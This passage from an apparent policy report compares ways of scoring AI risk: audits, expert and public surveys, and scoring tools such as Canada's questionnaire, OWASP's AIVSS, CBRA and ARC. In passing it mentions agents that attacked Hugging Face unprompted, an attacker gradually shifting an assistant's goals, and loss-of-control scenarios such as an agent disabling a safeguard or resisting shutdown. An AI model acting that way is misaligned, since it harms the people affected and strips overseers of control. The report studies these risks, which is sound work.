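The other gap is that the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its own safety framework, and these frameworks often commit developers to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Many developers promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. If a developer briefly considers a pause and then continues, an auditor could truthfully report that it kept its promise. Audits would reveal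 more if the law required frameworks to set measurable limits and state how the developer will respond if they are exceeded.

Two California bills from 2025 take other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. To counter this, the state would need to retest a random sample of certified models, as the colleges did with factories, and withdraw approval from bodies that missed serious faults. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report misconduct. Enrolment could exclude some unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's experience suggests it wouldn't make the rest honest without rechecks.

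On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its work, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see models before staff begin using them widely, which would fix the problem of late testing. But they might also come to share the company's outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument from earlier research that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial. The pledge would be more useful if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluators, and if they could publish a warning without the developer's permission.

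On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. For the auditor's approval to be informative about safety, the companies would have to agree on what the auditor examines, publish unfavourable reports as well as favourable ones, and name someone with the power to delay a release when the auditor finds a serious fault.

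## Surveys of experts and the public

Combining several properties into one risk score requires deciding how much each should count. Car insurers can work this out from millions of past claims. There are few such records for AI, and none for catastrophes that haven't happened, so the weights have to come largely from judgement. A survey collects that judgement from many people rather than only from the score's designer.

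### How experts ranked 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times, and between rounds the members see each other's answers and reasons without seeing names. This anonymity lets them change their minds because of a good argument without deferring to a famous colleague. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

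The panel considered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and then assuming that those institutions would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

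Without new safeguards, three risks tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between developers. Of these, dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%. Two other relevant risks, lack of capability or robustness and AI pursuing its own goals, were outside the top five.

Mean severity can be misleading, however, because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. The first could be the difference between thousands of deaths and millions, and the second between a bruise and a broken leg. AI pursuing its own goals had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information, which ranked fifth by mean severity. For a regulator worried about the worst outcomes, the chance of catastrophe is the more useful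 measure.

With pragmatic safeguards, that chance fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Closest of the eight properties | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Frontier capability | 120 | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Alignment | 125 | 9% |
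| False or misleading information | Hallucination | 71 | 5–10% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | Opacity and interpretability | 163 | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | Controllability | 127 | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | None | 127 | 5–10% |

The lower figures don't show that safeguards would work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described "pragmatic" efforts only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different measures. A risk with a higher initial figure also has more room to fall.

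### From risks to properties

The panel ranked risks, and a high-ranking risk doesn't necessarily make the matching property a good indicator. The study defines dangerous capabilities as those that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm, so a high severity score is partly built into the definition. The category also covers misuse, misaligned goals and accidents, so it includes more routes to catastrophe than a narrower category would.

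The Delphi study estimates the total harm from each of 24 risks, and doesn't compare systems that have a property with systems that lack it. Even perfect estimates would therefore not supply the weights for a score. For example, if tired drivers make 20% of trips and cause 2,000 deaths a year, and drunk drivers make 1% of trips and cause 1,000, a drunk trip is ten times as deadly as a tired one. An insurer assessing one driver needs the death rate per trip.

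The ranking still gives some support for weighting what a system could do more heavily than how often it fails at ordinary tasks when scoring it for catastrophic risk. The list includes both dangerous capabilities and a lack of capability, and the experts thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to be catastrophic, at least with safeguards in place. For a payroll system, the opposite weighting might make more sense.

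In written comments, one expert gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because its bad effects were better counted under the risks it contributes to. Another chose it as a top concern because people who can't interpret a model can't tell whether it is lying to them. Both connected opacity to other dangers. This fits the experimental evidence, which is stronger for opacity weakening other indicators than for opacity causing errors.

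### How far to trust the probabilities

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, states that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is a strong reason to act if the percentages are roughly right, but the paper describes them as a summary of what experts believe.

One problem is that the study's thresholds for catastrophe differ greatly in severity. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, a million deaths would equal more than $10 trillion in losses, over a hundred times the study's financial threshold. An expert who expected $100 billion in losses from fraud and one who expected a deadly pandemic would both have recorded a catastrophe.

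The scale may also have raised the estimates. People who divide points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, which could partly explain why respondents gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

An average can also hide disagreement among experts. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but that interval measures uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not how much they disagreed or whether that average is correct. The average would be the same if 80% of the experts had said 5% and the rest had said 87.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

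The choice of experts may also have affected the results. All of them had worked on AI risk or published about it, and some had nominated themselves. People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to specialize in its dangers. The paper also cites forecasting research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

### What experts expect from outside audits

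An earlier survey directly covered independent review, which isn't one of the 24 risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings by 76 experts of 27 safeguards against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and a group that includes chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

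For each of the four risks, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Almost two-thirds included such audits among their ten preferred measures, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Some experts, however, doubted that auditors would detect bias or harms that develop slowly. Reporting of safety incidents had somewhat broader support, with 70% to 91% agreement.

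These percentages show how many experts expected an audit to help, but not how much risk they thought it would remove. The researchers also told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. The factory trial in Gujarat showed how much those conditions matter, because audits there revealed little until someone changed who chose and paid the auditors. The survey therefore supports giving credit for a good audit, but an insurer still has to find out whether a particular audit was good.

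People from industry made up 17.2% of the 303 experts invited but only 7.9% of those who responded, so about six of the 52 invited from industry completed the survey. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical objections as a result.

The survey also asked about restricting risky capabilities, such as advanced autonomy and tool use, but this was not among the eight measures the paper recommends as priorities. However, the experts answered in August 2024, when far fewer companies used agents, and the incidents of 2026 might have changed some of their minds.

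### Why some risks frighten people more

Members of the public can judge risk by more than the number of people likely to be hurt. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactor accidents. Two factors explained much of the pattern in their ratings. The first, dread, was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfair in whom they harmed. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that seemed new, unobservable or slow to show their effects.

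Laypeople's ratings of risk rose mainly with dread, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it 20th.

If the same pattern applies to AI, a system that nobody can stop should frighten people through the first factor, and an opaque one through the second. A chatbot that gets a date wrong should frighten them less, because people make the same kind of mistake. A score based on public fear could then give hallucination too little weight, even if it causes more harm in a typical year.

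### Experiments on control and interpretability

Some researchers have changed a system's features and observed how people respond, because asking people what they fear doesn't show what they would accept. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast students' test results and paid them for accuracy. Participants could rely on a statistical model they knew was imperfect. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

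In a second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. People wanted some control but didn't seem to mind having very little. A company could therefore make an AI agent more acceptable by adding an approval button, even if users rarely refused anything. This makes public acceptance weak evidence that a system is controllable.

*Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People valued interpretability in systems with different levels of autonomy and accuracy, and valued it most when the stakes were high and resources scarce. Under those same conditions, however, they prioritized accuracy when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one. This preference is consistent with London's argument that patients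 benefit more from an accurate system than from an explanation.

The result also shows how much the framing of a question matters. Almost anyone will say that an AI system should explain itself if they can have the explanation without giving anything up. A survey that doesn't mention a trade-off will overstate how much the public would worry about opacity in a real decision. Both sets of experiments predate today's agents, so they are better evidence of how people respond to control and explanations in general than of what they think about any current product.

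### Where experts and the public differ

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two groups had similar views on two of the eight properties. In their own lives, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used, and 66% and 70%, respectively, were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

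Experts and the public disagreed much more about the overall effect of AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The Delphi panel, by contrast, gave several catastrophes a chance of more than one in ten. The two groups of experts answered different questions, but they also had different backgrounds. Pew looked for experts among people who had taken part in AI conferences, whereas the Delphi panel specialised in risk. A regulator who wants to use expert opinion has to decide which experts to ask, and that choice could change the weights as much as any new evidence.

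The clearest contrast is that the Delphi panel was concerned about dangerous capabilities, while in Slovic's account lack of control is an important source of public fear. These concerns can conflict. A passenger in a driverless taxi has almost no control, yet Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A score based on people's fears could rate the taxi as riskier than the drivers it replaces.

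### Whether fear of losing control is a mistake

Slovic argued that laypeople often lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out. One such concern is whether people consented to the risk. A rental applicant, for example, doesn't choose whether the landlord uses AI to screen her. She may reasonably prefer a system that makes slightly more mistakes if she can appeal against them.

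The Delphi results give this argument some support. The panel judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governments. Users and other affected people therefore have good reason to care who controls the risks, since they can do little about them themselves.

Control is also valuable because estimates can be wrong, and it is more valuable the less people know about a system. If a system turns out to be ten times as dangerous as its developer thought, people can withdraw it before most of the harm occurs, if they still have the means. Estimates of average harm leave out this benefit if they are calculated as though the developer's figures were correct.

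Even so, fear is not a good measure of the probability of harm. Public opinion can help a regulator decide how much it matters that people can refuse, appeal against or stop an AI system's decisions. Whether they actually can is a factual question, and the regulator should have someone test it because the forecasting experiments suggest that users would be easily satisfied.

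## Scoring tools: turning the properties into one number

Organisations that use many AI systems have to decide which ones to examine first, and a single score makes that easier. Several groups have therefore published tools that rate some of a system's properties and combine the ratings. The designers choose the weights and the rule for combining the ratings, and a different rule can reverse a ranking even if the ratings stay the same.

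### Adding points: Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Of the 169 risk points, 55 are for questions about data, 52 for the impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision.

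If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The level determines what the department has to do, including what kind of peer review it needs and how far people must be involved in the decisions.

Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III ("high impact"). With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II ("moderate impact"), but with 61 it gets no deduction and stays in Level III. A department just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to find one more point, whether or not the extra measure protects anyone.

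An algorithm that is hard to explain adds little to the score. Explainability shares the 15 algorithm points with other subjects, such as whether the system keeps learning in use, so it can't account for more than 9% of the total. In an earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave the algorithm section 6 points out of 126, or about 5%. The section's larger share doesn't necessarily mean that opacity counts for more, because the section now has nine questions instead of two.

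The emphasis on impact and data is defensible. If one department used an opaque model to sort mail and another used it to decide asylum claims, the second department's mistakes would do far more harm.

The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets little or no credit, but incautious for risk questions. A department that never asked its supplier whether anyone can explain the system's outputs could score lower on risk than one that asked and learned that nobody can.

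### Raising a software flaw's score

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, has a scoring system for flaws in AI agents called AIVSS, now in version 0.8. It starts from a flaw's rating under CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10 for software vulnerabilities, and raises it according to ten features of the agent:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

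AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy scores 0 if a person approves every action, 0.5 if the agent acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems. Opacity scores 0 if the agent's decisions are fully traceable, 0.5 if the logs are incomplete, and 1 if nobody can work out why it acted. Other factors include the agent's tools, its memory and its ability to change itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working method of attack exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

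In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The flaw has a CVSS rating of only 2.1, but the ten factors add up to 6.5. Adding the uplift of 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 to the CVSS rating gives a final score of 7.1, which OWASP classes as high. Opacity contributes 0.77 of that. If someone could fully trace the assistant's decisions, the score would be 6.3, which is medium.

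The same opacity would add 0.06 to a flaw rated 9.4, because little room remains below 10. In AIVSS, opacity and autonomy therefore raise the score most when the underlying flaw is minor. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent, for example by removing tools or adding approvals, because fixing the flaw alone would not reduce the score much.

OWASP's ten worked examples suggest that the factors may not separate agents very well. Opacity scores 1 in all ten, and autonomy scores 1 in nine. The uplift swaps only one pair of flaws in the ranking and breaks one tie. OWASP says it can reorder flaws considerably, and it could if the agents differed more. In these examples, the uplift mainly raises the number of flaws rated critical, from three under CVSS alone to seven, so a security team with too many urgent flaws would have more of them, in almost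 the same order.

### Multiplying the ratings

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) offers companies a simpler formula for judging AI products they buy:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without approval. Permission is what it can read, change or run, and impact is the most harm that one failure could plausibly do. Each is rated from 1 to 3. A tool that suggests marketing text is rated 1 on all four, for an overall score of 1.

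The Cloud Security Alliance calculates a score by multiplying four whole-number ratings from 1 to 3. It gives an agent that can change who has access to a company's live systems ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3. These multiply to 54, but the Alliance prints the result as 48, which no four ratings on that scale can produce. Its text also describes a five-point scale in one place, so two companies would have to agree on the scale before they could compare scores.

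Multiplying the ratings makes the score sensitive to each one. If the company required approval for every action, lowering the agent's autonomy rating from 2 to 1, the total would fall from 54 to 27. The Cloud Security Alliance considers this an advantage because it shows managers that modest limits can be worthwhile. But the score halves because of the numbers assigned to the autonomy levels, which isn't evidence that approvals would prevent half the harm. The experiments on automation suggest that the actual reduction depends on how closely people read what they approve.

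### Letting the highest rating decide

Adding and multiplying both let a low rating offset a high one. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to prevent this. An assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the authority to take actions, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. The assessor also assigns the agent to one of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy.

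A rating of 3 on any dimension, or the top level of autonomy, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent whose highest rating is 2 is medium-risk. Only an agent rated 1 on every dimension can be low-risk. ARC also calculates an average, with a threshold of 1.5 between low and medium, but the average never changes the tier, because any rating above 1 already makes the agent at least medium-risk, and if every rating is 1, the average is 1.

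Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their example is a decision-support system that only advises people but handles regulated data, such as medical records. Its average score is 1.42, below the threshold, but its score of 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the top tier.

Their transaction agent shows that a single rating can change a system's risk level. The agent makes purchases and payments, yet it gets a 1 for action authority, the rating for systems that can only read or advise. Under ARC's own definitions, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions gets a 3. That rating would move the agent from medium to high risk, although its average would rise only from 1.25 to 1.42. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same system differently, and these disagreements matter more under a rule based on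 the highest rating.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide who should have access to a system. It assesses the system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its use and safety record, then assigns the highest tier reached on any of these. A developer therefore can't lower a powerful agent's tier by describing it as an educational product.

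The four scoring tools give opacity and autonomy very different weights:

| Tool | How it combines ratings | Opacity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Adds points, then may deduct 15% | Part of a section worth 15 of 169 points | No section of its own |
| AIVSS | Adds an uplift, then multiplies by a mitigation factor | Up to a tenth of the gap between CVSS and 10 | Up to a tenth of the gap between CVSS and 10 |
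| CBRA | Multiplies | Only indirectly: complete action logs reduce the autonomy rating | Can triple the score |
| ARC | Takes the highest | Not rated | Can put an agent in the top tier by itself |

None of the four tools has a separate section or factor for hallucination, alignment or frontier capability. "Capabilities" in CBRA's name refers to what a product can do inside a company, which depends largely on its permissions. An insurer using any of these tools would need other evidence about the model itself.

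### How car engineers score controllability

Car engineers have been rating controllability for longer. The international standard ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For each dangerous situation that a fault could cause, engineers rate severity up to 3, exposure up to 4 and controllability up to 3. A higher controllability number means the driver or others nearby are less able to avoid the harm. The three ratings together determine how rigorous the engineering has to be, from ordinary quality management up through levels A to D.

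Steering that locks on a motorway could get the maximum ratings of 3, 4 and 3, which give level D. A fault that was just as severe and common but that nearly every driver could handle would get 3, 4 and 1, which give level B. The standard uses a lookup table, which matches the result of adding the three ratings as long as none is zero. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

Adding the ratings works reasonably well here because some of them correspond to measurable quantities. Controllability is 1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, 2 if at least 90% could, and 3 if fewer could. The top exposure rating covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, and the next covers 1% to 10%. Each step is roughly a tenfold change, so adding steps is like multiplying probabilities, just as you can multiply 10 by 100 by adding up their zeros.

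The AI tools don't tie their ratings to measurements in this way. A 2 for autonomy in CBRA, for example, doesn't correspond to any measured share of harmful actions. Planting wrong actions in an approval queue, as suggested earlier, could provide a measurement for controllability. A rating of 1 could then mean that supervisors caught at least 99% of the planted actions, matching the 99% threshold used for drivers.

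### The rule for combining decides the ranking

Two imaginary systems show how much the choice of rule matters. System A is a highly capable, opaque model that only answers questions, and its operator can switch it off at any time. System B is a moderately capable agent with moderate autonomy. Each property is rated from 1 to 3, where 3 is the riskiest.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Opacity | Lack of control | Sum | Product | Highest |
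|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |

Three insurers could agree on every fact about systems A and B and still set different premiums, because they combine the ratings differently. An insurer that added the ratings would charge the same premium for both systems, one that multiplied them would charge more for B, and one that used only the highest rating would charge more for A.

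The product also depends on the numbers that stand for low, medium and high. These ratings are ranks, so they show that high is worse than medium but not how much worse. The labels 1, 2 and 5 would be equally valid. With them, A's product would be 5 × 1 × 5 × 1 = 25 and B's would still be 16, so A would become the riskier system although neither had changed. The sum has the same weakness, since the tie at 8 would become 12 against 8. Only ranking systems by their highest rating gives the same order whatever the labels.

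Risk matrices, which are grids that combine a category for likelihood with a category for severity, have a similar problem. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a likelihood of 10% or more counts as high, and so does a loss of $1 million or more. A 9% chance of losing $900,000 is low in both categories, while a 20% chance of losing $100,000 is high in likelihood. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, but its expected loss is $20,000, compared with $81,000 for the first.

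Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when more severe harms tend to be less likely. AI systems may often fit that pattern, because a sensible company puts its tightest limits on the agents that could do the most damage.

OWASP warns users that equal differences between its scores don't represent equal differences in harm. It tells them to treat two flaws in the same severity band as equally urgent and not to average scores. This advice prevents people from reading too much into the gap between 9.4 and 9.7, but the deeper problem remains that the formula adds and multiplies ranks before it assigns the band.

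The right rule for combining the scores depends on how the harm happens. Multiplying them makes sense when a harm needs several properties at once, as in Carlsmith's argument about systems that seek power. But if the scale starts at 1, a missing property can't bring the result to zero, even when it makes the harm impossible. Adding the scores makes sense when the properties cause separate harms, and taking the highest score makes sense when one property is enough by itself. A single score for all harms applies the same rule to each, so it will be wrong for some.

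### Counting the same property twice

Some ratings overlap. In CBRA, the impact rating measures the most harm a failure could do given the permissions and autonomy the company has granted. If a company gives an agent wider access and its permission rating rises from 1 to 3, its impact rating may well rise from 1 to 3 too. That one decision would then multiply the score by nine instead of three.

Overlap is also likely in any score that combines benchmarks, since about half of the safety benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined were closely correlated with general capability. A designer can reduce the overlap by merging correlated ratings or giving each a smaller weight, but both methods require data on many systems.

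Using the highest rating avoids double counting, because two 3s have the same effect as one. But every added dimension gives a system another chance to reach the top tier. If each of twelve unrelated dimensions had a 10% chance of a 3, about 72% of systems would get at least one 3 (1 − 0.9^12). Four of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues describe are high-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is medium-risk, because it stores information from the current session and can read internal files. If most systems end up in the top tier, a regulator can no longer use the score to decide which to examine first.

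### When safeguards on paper offset a dangerous property

When a score gives credit for safeguards, good documentation may hide a serious danger. Canada's questionnaire limits this by capping the deduction for safeguards at 15%. A system with the maximum risk score would still score 85% and stay in the top level.

AIVSS allows a larger reduction. OWASP describes the CVSS rating as a floor, but the mitigation factor applies to the entire total, so it can bring the score below that rating. In OWASP's example, an attacker uses an agent to infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS rating is 9.4 and the final AIVSS score is 9.9. With strong mitigations, the score would be 6.6, which is well below the floor and only medium severity. OWASP requires evidence that safeguards work under realistic conditions and assumes there are no safeguards unless the assessor shows otherwise. The score therefore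 depends on how strictly assessors apply that requirement.

A veto, such as ARC's rule that a single 3 decides the tier, prevents this kind of trade, but it also removes some of the reward for improvement. ARC's typical autonomous agent has four 3s, so its developer could fix three of those problems without changing the tier. Liu and colleagues respond to the objection that their rule could discourage useful products by arguing that spotting dangerous features early helps developers build safeguards in time. That is plausible, but a company also needs to see whether it is making progress. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping every individual rating alongside the total, which would solve this problem for any of the tools.

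Publishing a score gives developers and their customers a reason to improve it in the easiest way available. In Canada, departments answer the questions about their own systems, although they must publish the results and may have to produce evidence. Publication lets outsiders challenge implausible answers, but when companies use scoring tools privately, outsiders may never see the ratings.

### Two indexes from late 2026

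Other scores rate the model instead of the deployment. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one, the Safety Index, on 1 December. It combines five sets of tests that measure how often a model refuses harmful requests on subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and child safety, and how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would lose points.

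Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, left bias, manipulation and privacy out of its index because the right answer in those areas depends on judgement or context. It plans to add deception, flattery and malicious use of tools. The index therefore covers part of alignment with values. It leaves out opacity, interpretability, autonomy, hallucination, controllability and independent review. The company compares capability with safety on a separate chart.

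This scope excludes behaviour like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody asked them to attack anyone, so testing their responses to harmful requests would have missed the problem. The index would be more useful to a buyer choosing a public chatbot than to one choosing an agent.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents an index built around the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated job, then left the original versions out of the score in case models had memorised them.

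Users can switch between a model's average result and its worst result on each item. The worst-case scores are 15 to 37 points lower. Some of that drop would occur even without any special weakness, because a model that passed each of five versions of an item 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time.

Differences between models are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both average 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50. Someone with a harmful purpose can keep rewording a request until one version works, so the worst-case score is more relevant to deliberate misuse than the average.

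The dashboard also lets users decide how much capability should count:

Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's capability on a scale up to 100, and *w* is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 88 and a capability of 50, and a weak one has 72 and 10. With no weight on capability, the strong model looks safer, by 88 to 72. With equal weights, the weak model looks safer, by about 80 to 66. The ranking reverses when *w* is about 0.25. Whether *w* should be above or below that point depends on which harms the user cares about, so an experiment can't settle it.

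The dashboard has no separate score for opacity, independent review or hallucination in everyday use. Its category for loss of control covers how models behave in tests, but not what permissions customers give them or whether anyone could stop the models in practice. Its results also differ sharply from grades based on company conduct. It gives xAI's models a C+, while the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F.

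Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small, and people may misjudge their own understanding, but the results suggest that users can find a score's meaning easier to understand than its limits.

### Whether the scores predict harm

A useful score should be higher for systems that later cause more harm. Liu and colleagues report no comparison of ARC scores with later harm, and their seven profiles are illustrations rather than assessments of real products. OWASP describes its 0.67 figure for strong mitigations as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their safeguards work. Canada's instructions explain how to assign each level but give no rates of wrongful decisions for systems at that level.

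Emmerson and colleagues checked parts of their method. The AI models that graded the answers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. A human judge found that 83% of a sample of reworded items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. These checks covered how reliably the dashboard measures responses to test items, but not whether models with lower scores do more damage. Of the work discussed so far, Huang and colleagues' study of 13 models came closest to a test of prediction, but its failures were simulated.

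To check a scoring tool properly, researchers would record scores in advance and count incidents afterwards. Suppose 200 agents score high and 800 score medium, and over a year 4% of the first group and 1% of the second cause a serious incident. The score would be informative, because high-scoring agents would be four times as likely to cause one. But eight agents in each group would cause incidents, so a regulator who inspected only the high-scoring agents would miss half of those that did.

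Safeguards complicate the comparison between scores and harm. Canada requires more safeguards for systems at higher levels, and ARC recommends outside validation and continuous monitoring for its top tier. If those measures work well, high-scoring systems may cause no more harm than lower-scoring ones, and the score will appear useless even though it correctly identified which systems needed safeguards. Researchers would need to record each system's safeguards and compare systems that have similar safeguards.

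Canada may be the best place to try this, because departments have to publish their final assessments. Researchers could compare those assessments with how often people successfully appeal against the decisions. The result would apply to government decisions about individuals, but would be of little use for judging the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control.

### Separate thresholds for each harm

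A regulator can estimate each kind of harm separately and set a limit for it, instead of combining properties into one number. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach, following discussions with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A risk tier pairs a range of expected harm with the measures a developer must take if its system falls in that range. The developer commits to those measures before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

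The tiers are based on a risk model, which traces the steps from a system's properties to the harm. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on small hospitals, 1% succeed and each success costs $5 million, so the yearly damage is $50 million. Tests suggest that a new AI model would raise the success rate to 1.5%, which would add $25 million a year. If the regulator allows at most $20 million in added damage, the developer can't release the AI model as it is.

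A filter that removed 40% of the increase would reduce the added harm to $15 million, and the developer could go ahead. If the filter might remove only 10%, the added harm could be $22.5 million, so the developer would need better evidence first. Good documentation would help only if it provided that evidence. The properties matter here because they affect the estimate. For example, capability raises the attackers' success rate, and opacity may leave testers less sure how the model will behave.

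The same AI model could be in a lower tier for another harm. A risk model for biological weapons, for example, would have to include the laboratory work that most novices in the earlier trial failed to complete even with AI advice, and what trained attackers could achieve.

Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates wherever possible. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because organisations already report many attacks, and because minor incidents will probably come before major ones. A grid of likelihood and severity can still be useful for presenting the results, but they want each category to correspond to actual quantities. This would make it easier to spot the kind of error Cox described.

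Numbers are much less reliable for loss of control, where possible outcomes vary enormously, and for damage to people's rights. Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios for these harms. The top tier would be the full scenario, such as an agent that nobody can shut down, and lower tiers would be partial versions, such as an agent that disables one safeguard in a test. If developers can't use tiers either, they would fall back on capability thresholds, which are easier to test but show only the minimum a model can do.

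This approach needs far more work than a questionnaire. Developers know their models but not how many criminals would use them, so Caputo and colleagues want public bodies such as AISI to supply information about threats. Someone also has to make the political decision about how much harm is acceptable. An invented probability is no more reliable than an invented rating, but critics can compare a forecast of 15 successful attacks with the number that occur.

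A regulator who needs a single answer can still get one by allowing release only if the system is within the limit for every harm. An excellent record on bias would not offset exceeding the limit for attacks on hospitals. This rule is a veto like ARC's, but it uses an estimate of harm instead of a rating from 1 to 3.
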